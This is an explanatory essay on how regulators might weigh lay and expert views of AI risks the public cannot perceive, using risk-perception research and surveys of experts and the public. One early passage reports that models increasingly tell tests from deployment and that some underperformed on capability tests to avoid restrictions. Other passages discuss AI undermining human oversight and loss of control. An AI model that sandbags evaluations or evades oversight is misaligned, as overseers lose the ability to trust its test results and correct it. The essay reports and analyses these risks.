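# Weighing lay stakeholder input on AI risks the public cannot directly perceive

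## Risks known only through models and testimony

Governments, regulators and companies often ask the public about a technology before deciding what to do with it. For many technologies, some of the people they ask have experienced the hazard themselves, such as residents under a flight path who hear the aircraft. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is different, at least for the gravest harms researchers have proposed. Nobody has yet seen AI systems permanently escape human control, and neither a shop assistant nor a professor of computer science can tell how likely that is by inspecting a system. The shop assistant would still suffer the consequences, and so has a claim to a say. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give the shop assistant's view relative to the professor's, and on which points.

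An *imperceptible risk* is one that people know only through models, tests, instruments or testimony, not through their own observation. A *lay participant* is someone who takes part in a consultation without specialist training in the risk. An *expert* has specialist knowledge of the question asked; being clever or senior is not enough. A *stakeholder* is any person or organisation that the decision affects, with or without expertise. For example, an AI company and a nurse whose hospital is about to adopt the company's system are both stakeholders.

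### Hazards that escape the senses

The best-known account of such risks is *Risk Society* (1992) by the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, first published in 1986. Its opening chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (1986), compares excrement in the streets of medieval cities, which people could see and smell, with radiation and pesticide residues, which people learn they have been exposed to from someone with a detector or a laboratory. Beck called theories, experiments and measuring instruments the "sensory organs" of science, and held that many modern hazards become visible as hazards only through them.

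Beck compares a worker who loses a job with someone whose daily tea contains the insecticide DDT. The worker knows what has happened without statistics, but the tea drinker cannot check whether the DDT is there, in what dose, or whether that dose does any harm over a week or over thirty years. Beck says such people lose part of their "cognitive sovereignty", meaning they can no longer judge for themselves how they are affected. He also notes, following the philosopher David Hume, that causes are always inferred. Even after a laboratory has measured the concentration of DDT, somebody still has to argue that this concentration causes illness and that a particular industry caused the contamination.

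This account fits AI less well because the risk of losing control of AI is harder to measure. A chemist can measure DDT in tea, and a second chemist can repeat the measurement. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the science of whether humans might lose control of AI "nascent". Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) finds no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

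### Opacity, distance and novelty

Technical opacity, long time horizons and a lack of precedent each hide AI risks from view. All three can apply to the same risk, but each needs a different remedy.

AI systems are technically opaque because developers train them on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and then find out what they do largely by testing them. Developers must therefore infer from safety tests whether a model will behave equally well in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, found it increasingly common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. Testing a chemical such as DDT does not raise this problem.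 Members of the public learn almost nothing about this risk from chatting with such a model, even for a year, and professional testers may learn less than the test scores suggest.

A long time horizon makes a risk hard to judge even when its mechanism is easy to follow. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which society comes to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control erodes. A hospital might let a system rank its patients, and a ministry might later let one draft its budget. Each step would seem convenient, and there may be no day on which anyone could observe the loss. Similar delays have occurred with chemicals. Chemists first proposed that the coolant CFC damaged the ozone layer in 1974, by Beck's reckoning about forty-five years after its discovery. Refrigerators had seemed safe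 for decades, but that was no evidence about CFC's effect on the ozone layer.

AI that does AI research is the clearest example of a risk without precedent. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months. No society has been through that, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, as insurers do with car crashes. Partial precedents have begun to appear. In September 2026 METR's president briefed a US Senate subcommittee on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and on wider patterns across the industry (published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Such incidents are evidence about whether AI agents do things their developers did not intend, but estimating how often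 that would end in catastrophe requires a further inference.

Estimates without precedent are still possible. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. But an estimate of this kind is only as good as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined the problem in *Probing the Improbable*, whose abstract the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009). When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the figure is really the probability of the disaster *if the expert's argument is sound*. The full probability has two parts:

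P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the probability of a harm at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that its theory, model or arithmetic contains a mistake, in which case the probability would be 10%. The total probability is then 0.095% + 0.5%, or about 0.6%. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, which is hard to estimate without a track record.

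People can recognize many AI harms without models or expert testimony. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and nonconsensual sexual images. Someone who finds a fabricated nude of herself circulating at work knows she has been harmed and can describe the experience better than any engineer. She can say little about how common such harm is, and specialists can't say much more, since their review finds that systematic data on prevalence are limited.

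### Experts are inferring too

Some AI risks are hard for experts as well as lay people to perceive, as a METR study from November 2026 shows. METR staff worked at the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data to judge how much faster the company was improving its models. They concluded that the pace on well-specified tasks was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. Scores on a composite benchmark grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

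These specialists had rare access, and the question was only how fast the models were improving. Judging how dangerous the models are would take several more steps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. An outside expert who reads the assessment must therefore take METR's word for much of it. A newspaper reader is even further from the evidence. The one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave a single figure, "around twice as quickly", with no range.

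Experts and lay people differ in degree, since everyone in this chain reasons from partial evidence and relies on somebody's testimony. The difference still matters because a METR analyst can ask whether a benchmark score reflects real ability or practice at the benchmark, and can investigate, while most newspaper readers can do neither.

Beck criticized the view that science "determines" risks and the population merely "perceives" them, and his criticism holds against anyone who thinks experts are free of assumptions. At one point he also says that risks and perceptions of risk are the same thing, which cannot literally be true, because DDT in tea either harms the drinker or does not, whatever anyone believes. His more careful position is that public criticism and science need each other, because without scientific argument the critics could not detect the "invisible" thing they fear.

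### What "how risky is it?" asks

Much of the trouble in comparing lay and expert answers starts with the question. "How risky is this system?" runs together three things.

- **Probability** is how likely a stated harm is within a stated period.
- **Severity** is how bad the harm would be if it happened. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) measures the severity of a loss of control by how many people it affects and how badly, and treats the difficulty of stopping the harm as a separate dimension.
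- **Acceptability** is whether people should have to bear that probability of that harm, given what they get in return and what the alternatives are.

Three people can all call a system "very risky" and mean different things. One thinks an accident is likely. Another thinks an accident is very unlikely but would kill thousands. The third has no view on either point but objects that a company is imposing the danger on people who never agreed to it. A survey that records only their answer of "very risky" would make them appear to agree. Feelings such as dread also affect the answers.

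Specialists can also give answers that sound contradictory but address different questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The low-risk finding concerns what the models were likely to do, while the threshold marks the point at which Anthropic had decided it should take notice, so a model can cross it while catastrophe remains unlikely.

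The usual way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.001% chance of a million deaths both give an expected loss of ten lives. The philosopher Huw Price concludes in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wrote the piece because even well-qualified commentators on AI had overlooked this.

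Multiplying a risk's probability by its potential loss does not settle whether the risk is acceptable. Boslough (2019) defends a form of cost-benefit analysis that compares the cost of reducing a catastrophic risk with the expected loss avoided, but acknowledges that others find the method too restrictive when the future of the planet is at stake. Both sides could accept the same probabilities and still disagree. Expected losses also do not show who bears them. An official German finding held that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average", although some children near industrial plants had dangerous levels of lead. Beck criticized the finding by pointing out that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. The sociologist Lau took disagreements among scientific experts as a sign that scientific knowledge alone cannot settle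 whether to accept a technological risk. The distinction between matters of fact and matters of value becomes important when a regulator has to decide whom to consult on which questions.

### Ways of asking

"Consulting the public" covers several procedures, and their results are evidence of different things. In the table below, a *mini-public* is a group of randomly selected residents whom the organisers bring together to learn about and discuss an issue.

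| Procedure | Who answers | What happens first | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample meant to represent the population | Usually nothing | Individual opinions as they stand |
| Open consultation | Anyone who chooses to reply | Respondents inform themselves, or don't | Comments and arguments from the self-selected |
| Deliberative poll | A mini-public, usually beside a control group | Balanced briefing and discussion | Individual opinions before and after |
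| Citizens' assembly | A mini-public, often over several weekends | Evidence from witnesses, then long discussion | Joint recommendations |
| Structured survey of experts | Specialists who meet a stated criterion | Sometimes a look at one another's answers | Individual estimates, often probabilities |

An open consultation may draw responses from specialists as well as the public. When the US government was preparing its AI Action Plan in 2025, METR sent comments recommending, among other things, measuring how far leading developers had automated their own research. A count of responses to such a call mixes specialist bodies with companies, campaigners and worried individuals, in proportions that nobody chose.

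Asking insiders does not guarantee good evidence either. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, judged that a survey of staff about their use of the company's models gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to similar surveys, meaning answers whose confidence matches how often they are right.

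### The licensing case

To compare methods more easily, suppose that a regulator must decide whether to license a new AI system that would run much of a country's pharmaceutical research and freight. The regulator defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, and asks a group of specialists how likely the system is to cause one within ten years. Their answers range from 0.1% to 2%. Even at the minimum death toll, the expected loss ranges from 10 to 200 lives. If the regulator refused, the country would get new medicines and cheaper goods later or not at all. The case is plausible, since Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control* reports that industry insiders have called for a global licensing regime for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

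Specialists are better placed than lay participants to estimate the probability of harm, because they have read the test results and know how a test can mislead. A lay participant's estimate would mostly repeat that of the last specialist they heard, and a majority vote cannot change the true probability. But the specialists' estimates differ by a factor of twenty, so a regulator who defers to them must still choose which ones to follow. Even if they all agreed on 0.1%, the regulator would still have to decide whether that is low enough. A specialist who says "only 1 in 1,000, so grant the licence" is also judging what risk other people should accept. Beck thought technical experts were often mistaken about this because they assume what the public finds acceptable without finding out.

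The opposite answer is to follow the public. A distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, which *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) applies to AI, helps explain its appeal. A risk belongs to whoever makes the decision. A sixteenth-century sailor who crosses the Atlantic *takes* the risk of capture by pirates, while people who have no part in a decision are exposed to its dangers. In the licensing case, the company and the regulator take the risk and the residents are exposed, unless they have some part in the decision. But the residents' views on the licence depend on their beliefs about a system they can't observe. A resident might oppose the licence because they believe a catastrophe is as likely as not, yet be willing to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of one. If the specialists who give low estimates are right, a regulator who counts that resident as a "no" is acting on the resident's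 mistaken estimate, against the resident's own values.

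## How lay people judge a hazard they cannot see

A resident who thinks the licensed AI system has an even chance of causing a catastrophe has based that estimate on things such as news stories, a feeling about technology companies or the opinions of friends, not on direct observation. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people make such judgements, mostly about hazards like nuclear power and pesticides.

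### From nine scales to two factors

Researchers who study this mainly use the *psychometric method*, in which people rate many hazards on many numerical scales and the researchers look for patterns in the ratings. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published the founding study in 1978. They recruited 76 people in Oregon through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and asked them about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power.

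Some participants first judged the risk of dying from each item, while others judged its benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scaled the rest from there, so an item that seemed twice as risky got a 20. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable as it stood, and if not, how many times safer it would have to be. Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans, closely matching the original wording. The scales ask whether:

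- people take on the risk voluntarily
- death comes at once or later
- those exposed know the risk precisely
- science knows it precisely
- personal skill can prevent the harm
- the risk is new or old
- it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- people have learned to live with it or dread it at gut level
- a mishap is likely to be fatal

Many of these ratings rise and fall together. In the repeat study, hazards that participants thought the exposed public understood poorly were mostly ones they thought science understood less well too (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). *Factor analysis* uses such correlations to replace many scales with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. Each scale has a *loading* on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the two move together. Two factors, which researchers call *dread* and *unknown*, captured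 80% of the variation in the nine scales in 1978 and 84% in the repeat. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems catastrophic, uncontrollable, fatal and frightening, and high on unknown if it seems new, delayed and poorly understood.

The two factors were less distinct at first. In 1978 the gut-level dread scale loaded 0.67 on one factor and 0.60 on the other, and Fischhoff and colleagues called the factors "technological risk" and "severity". The current names, dread and unknown, come from later work, which Slovic summarised in *Perception of risk* (1987). Slovic's map of 81 hazards used these two factors as its axes, and lay people's sense of risk followed the dread axis most closely.

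### Why nuclear power came first and twentieth

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups to judge the risk of the 30 items. The three lay groups were 40 League members, 30 students and 25 members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people who did community service. The fourth group was 15 "experts" chosen for their professional work in risk assessment. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, the Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it twentieth.

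The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean yearly deaths. Their ratings correlated at 0.92 with the best available estimates of annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. All four groups gave similar ratings on the nine scales, so the experts also saw nuclear power as dreaded, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, but unlike the lay groups, they didn't count those features towards its risk. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk judgements of the League members and students almost perfectly.

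*Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll to lay people's fear of a disaster. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official US assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in a given year. These figures are not fully comparable, because respondents may have counted deaths from later cancers, which "prompt" excludes.

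### Where AI falls on the map

Neither the 1978 study nor its repeat included AI, so the placements below are inferences from each risk's characteristics. Active and passive loss of control appear separately, as they do in Bengio and colleagues' work.

| Feature that raises the score | Factor | Active loss of control | Passive loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm comes later | Unknown | Unclear | Yes |
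| Exposed people don't know the risk precisely | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Science doesn't know it precisely | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| New | Unknown | Yes | Partly |
| Involuntary | Both | Yes, for most people | Partly, since many steps are choices |
| Personal skill can't prevent it | Dread | Yes | Mostly |
| Kills many at once | Dread | Possibly | Not directly |
| Frightening at gut level | Dread | Probably | Probably not |
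| Likely to be fatal | Dread | Possibly | Not directly |

Both risks score high on the unknown factor, but only active loss of control clearly scores high on dread. This difference may matter a good deal, because being unknown does not seem to alarm people by itself. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that perceived risk was about 4.4 points higher for each one-unit increase in a hazard's dread score and about 4.5 points lower for each one-unit increase in its unknown score, on a scale where the riskiest item averaged 77. By that pattern, people would worry about an AI system that escapes its operators but give little thought to a ministry that slowly stops making its own decisions.

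However, the hazards that participants thought the exposed public understood least included food colouring, food preservatives and vaccinations, which most people consider mild. A list with more hazards that are both obscure and deadly might have given a different result. Ratings of a hazard can also change over time. Nuclear power stood out on both the dread and unknown factors in 1978, but by 2013, when Fox-Glassman and Weber collected their data, it ranked only tenth of the 30 items on the unknown factor, while still scoring very high on dread.

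### Examples and feelings

The two factors describe which hazards worry people, but not how people judge them. One way is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called *availability*. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, participants estimated how often various causes kill and got the order roughly right, but they thought homicide killed about as many Americans as stroke, when stroke actually killed about eleven times as many. Murders make the news more often than strokes, so examples of them come to mind more easily.

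People have no real AI catastrophe to recall, so availability should lead them to neglect the risk unless films or a recent incident supply a substitute. Any incident could change opinion quickly, and not always in one direction. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared two small surveys from just before and just after the 1986 reactor accident. Dread of nuclear power and people's sense of how well its risks were known both rose, but perceived severity fell. Perhaps the real accident, however bad, was less deadly than the one people had imagined, but the sample is too small to establish this.

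People can also rely on feelings instead of analysis. When they use the *affect heuristic*, they judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing by their overall good or bad feeling about it, so people who like a technology judge it more useful and safer than people who dislike it do. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that students' judgements of risk and benefit became more negatively correlated under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis. In a second experiment, they gave people information about only the risk or only the benefit of a technology, and people tended to change their estimate of the other as well. For example, people told that nuclear power's benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of its risk.

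*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this opposition between risk and benefit as a consistent pattern across gene technology, nuclear energy and other fields. The 1978 study and its repeat found no such relationship, but in both, one group judged the risks and another the benefits, so neither study could detect a feeling that influences both of a person's judgements. A name alone may trigger this feeling. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risks, without the word "nuclear".

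For AI, the heuristic could lead people to underestimate or overestimate risk. A person who enjoys using a chatbot every day may conclude that AI research agents are safe, while a person whose employer has replaced colleagues with software may conclude that these agents are deadly. Neither experience is much evidence about whether a system will escape human control.

### Judgements borrowed from other people

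People who know little about a hazard can still judge it by whether they trust those in charge of it. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich tested this idea in 2000 by asking students how risky and beneficial 25 hazards were, how much they knew about each, and how far they trusted the authorities managing it. For hazards the students knew little about, those with more trust saw lower risks and higher benefits, but trust made no significant difference for hazards they knew well.

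Hardly anyone knows much about how frontier AI developers test their models, so lay judgements of AI risk probably depend heavily on trust in developers and regulators. People will then underrate the risk if they trust a careless regulator and overrate it if they distrust a careful one. Perceived risk could also affect trust, since someone who already thinks a technology is dangerous has a reason to distrust the officials who permit it. Either way, a survey question about how risky AI is will partly measure what people think of AI companies and regulators.

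Most of what people hear about a risk they cannot perceive has been relayed by several others. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why some risks that technical experts consider minor cause strong public concern. In this account, scientists, journalists, campaigners and officials each select, simplify and interpret reports of a hazard as they pass them on. The public response can end up much larger or smaller than the technical assessment would suggest. The framework explains past episodes better than it predicts new ones, because it does not identify in advance which hazards will cause more concern and which will cause less.

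In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman describes how an assumption in a model came to be reported as an estimate. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, had assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction in a model. The Global Priorities Project, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, including an AI takeover, wrote in its own report that Stern had "suggested" the figure, and called it an "estimate" in a full-page quotation. *The Atlantic* then reported that a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. A critic on Tumblr traced the figure back to the model, and the group and the magazine both published corrections. A reader who saw only the article had no way to notice the problem, and the journalist probably had not noticed it either.

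People's values also affect how they judge risk. *Cultural cognition*, a theory that the law professor Dan Kahan developed with colleagues, holds that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit their group's values, and to regard the scientists who make those claims as experts. In their 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, which most of the American participants knew little about, people with different values held similar views until they read a short, balanced account of its possible risks and benefits. Those who favoured free enterprise and traditional authority then became more positive about it, while those who favoured equality and collective action became more worried. If AI risk becomes a mark of political identity, one group could overrate it and another neglect it after reading the same briefing.

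### When a terrible risk gets ignored

Based on the psychometric map, we would expect people to worry a great deal about a catastrophe that is new, involuntary and deadly on a large scale. Sandman agrees that such features usually raise concern, which he calls "outrage". People will probably accept a hazard that kills 50 people a year across a country, but certainly not one with a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone in a neighbourhood of 5,000 within a decade, even though the expected yearly toll is the same.

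Most people do little about extinction risks. Sandman argues that "awful" and "unlikely" suggest opposite responses and few people can hold both in mind, so they focus on one and overreact or underreact. When the catastrophe is as large as an AI takeover, several things encourage underreaction. Some people find the fear unbearable and deny the danger. Others see nothing they could do about it, or don't consider it their job. Many treat "extremely unlikely" as "impossible", especially when the disaster is bigger than any they have heard of. These are a practitioner's arguments, not experimental results, but they show why a consultation cannot treat silence about a risk as acceptance of it. A resident who never mentions AI catastrophe may have judged it tolerable, may have assumed it can't happen, or may prefer not to think about it.

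### Two objections to the psychometric studies

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the method explains much less than it appears to. Most early analyses first averaged each hazard's ratings across all participants, which cancels out the differences between people. When Sjöberg looked at individual ratings, the standard scales explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk. He also thought the scales left out an important factor, the sense that a technology tampers with nature. And he thought people might feel dread because they judge something risky, rather than the other way around.

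Fox-Glassman and Weber partly accept this, acknowledging that averages lose detail and probably make individuals look more consistent than they are. The 84% figure is also easy to misread, because it describes how well two factors summarise the nine scales. In their data, the same two factors explained about 60% of the variation in average perceived risk. The best defence of the averages is that they help explain why a population worries more about nuclear power than about bicycles. They are a poor guide to why a particular resident opposes a licence, so a regulator who wants to know that has to ask the resident.

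The second objection concerns the comparison with experts. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public or more accurately. Some of the differences in later studies could have come from age, sex or education instead of expertise. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) adds that the belief in experts' greater accuracy rested on a single study, the one with 15 experts. Those 15 can hardly have had specialist knowledge of all the hazards they rated, which ranged from mountain climbing to spray cans. The researchers had also asked for "risk" without making clear that they would check the answers against deaths, so lay people may have done badly because they did not know they were supposed to estimate deaths.

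In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) made a fairer comparison by asking life insurance underwriters and university students directly how often various conditions kill. The underwriters did only slightly better, on several measures. Both groups ranked the conditions in roughly the right order but overestimated the chance of dying from them.

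These results weaken the claim that experts see risks accurately while the public does not. They weaken the findings about dread much less, because those findings rely only on lay ratings. They do not settle whether counting dread towards risk is a mistake or a reasonable value judgement.

### What users of generative AI notice

The studies above mostly concern older technologies. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about AI that produces text and images. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot named Waso, covering 12 ways such systems fail, and had eight specialists in responsible AI check them. Each participant saw one scenario. About half read only what someone was using Waso for, such as finding a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and said what might go wrong.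 The others also read what went wrong and judged how likely it was.

Participants mostly named failures they could see on the screen. Among the answers about what might go wrong, 27.8% mentioned poor output and 26.7% mentioned invented facts. Participants rarely brought up malicious use or the way developers collect and use data, although both are common in public reports of AI incidents. Those who did not use generative AI mentioned data collection more often than users did, and one called the technology a product of "theft". This roughly fits the availability heuristic, since users recall the errors they have met, and using a chatbot does not show them where its training data came from.

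The affect heuristic also fits some of the results. Users had much more favourable opinions of generative AI than non-users, and when participants explained their views on its capabilities, more than half of the explanations were entirely positive. But people who already liked AI may have been more likely to start using it, so the survey can't show that pleasant experience lowered anyone's sense of risk.

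People sometimes fail to mention risks they consider likely. Participants rarely raised misuse unprompted, yet those who read about it tended to rate it as more likely than other failures, and everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays called it very likely. The study design may partly explain the omission, since most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves misusing AI.

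Participants rated physical injury as less likely than other harms. Injuries are also the rarest harm in public incident reports, so the rating may be accurate, though it could reflect neglect of the risk. One participant gave another reason for the low rating, saying they would not ask a chatbot for a recipe when a friend's allergy could make a mistake fatal.

The sample was far from typical, since about 93% of participants used generative AI and 85% used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a survey that Li and colleagues cite. None of the 24 scenarios involved an AI system escaping human control, so the results apply to risks that are hidden from users but well documented elsewhere. If regular users overlook even those risks, they are unlikely to learn much from using chatbots about a catastrophe that nobody has seen.

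## Where experts and the public differ on AI

People who build or study AI know more about it than most users, so they may judge its risks differently. Three studies, two of them based on 2024 surveys, compare experts with the public. In all three, experts were much more positive about AI. The groups disagreed less about which harms deserve attention.

### A wide gap on benefits

The most detailed comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In August 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Between August and October it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, defined as people living in the United States who worked on AI and had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024.

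| Share who said that | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will be good for elections | 11% | 9% |
| They are highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
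| They are highly concerned about less human connection | 37% | 57% |
| They are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| They are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| AI is very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on benefits. The team, at University College London, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world in June and July 2024 and compared their answers with a 2023 government survey of the British public. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives. The comparison is rough because one survey was global and the other British, and they took place a year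 apart. But researchers based in Britain answered much like those elsewhere.

### Closer agreement on harms

When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms from the British survey, the researchers chose the same top three as the public: disinformation, data use without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction. Researchers were, if anything, stricter than the public about training data. Nearly half wanted AI companies to get explicit permission before training on someone's text or images, compared with 37% of the British public, although a quarter of the public said they didn't know.

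Experts can expect more benefit from AI than the public does while seeing many of the same dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues (2025) of 2,352 AI scientists, which sorted people by how much risk and benefit they saw. About 41% of the scientists saw a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists saw a lot of benefit without a lot of risk.

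In the American survey, however, the public was more than twice as likely as experts to be highly concerned about job losses, and more likely to expect major harm to humans. The survey did not define "major harm", so respondents may have been thinking of anything from faked videos to human extinction.

### How much risk a benefit can offset

People who agree about AI's risks and benefits can still reach different verdicts, because they may weigh the risks differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Misalignments in AI Perception* by comparing 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to consider humans a threat. Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, on six-point scales for how likely the scenario was within ten years, how risky it would be for them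 personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it overall.

Experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and felt better about them. In their overall verdicts, the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, and experts gave it a third as much. A one-point rise in a scenario's benefit would therefore offset a two-point rise in its risk for the public and a three-point rise for experts.

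If these weights are right, more accurate information about AI would not remove all of the disagreement, since part of it concerns how to weigh risk against benefit. However, each person gave all the ratings together, so the weights may partly reflect a general feeling about AI (the affect heuristic). They also come from a wide mix of scenarios, many of them mild, so a regulator could not apply them to a risk of 10,000 deaths.

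Benefit mattered more than risk to both experts and the public, so a consultation that covers only risk leaves out the larger influence on whether people will accept a technology.

### What the 3% figure measures

The London survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 researchers who answered, only 3.4% named existential risk, which the team defined as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the field of AI safety, which they think gives too much attention to speculative, long-term risks.

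The figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. In one answer under "safety", a researcher warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, was approaching before anyone was ready. Adding these four categories to the original one gives 12%, though the true total may be lower because each answer could be counted in up to three categories. Some answers about malicious use may also have concerned catastrophes, but most researchers still named something else.

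A more serious problem is that asking people to name their greatest worry does not measure how likely they think each risk is. Suppose that 100 researchers each see a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and are nearly certain that it will spread misinformation. Three name extinction as their top worry and 97 name misinformation. In a second group of 100, three people see a 50% chance of extinction and name it, while the other 97 see no chance. In each group, 3% name extinction, but the average estimate of its probability is 5% in the first and 1.5% in the second.

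O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not ask for probabilities. They criticise a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similar disaster, because it treated researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future. That may be a good reason to distrust researchers' probability estimates, but the 3% figure is still not evidence that researchers consider extinction unlikely.

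Researchers' answers also varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable, as about half did. Of those, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the others. The others were much more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%).

### A panel of risk specialists

People who study AI's dangers professionally give a more alarming picture. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 of them, conducted between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, specialists in that risk divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was within five years.

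The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The panel still gave every risk at least a 5% chance if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

"Catastrophic" included outcomes far short of extinction, such as more than a million deaths, financial losses of over $100 billion or a global loss of privacy. A panellist could therefore give a high figure while expecting nobody to die. The percentages can't be compared directly with the London survey's 3%, or with the chance of 10,000 deaths in the licensing case.

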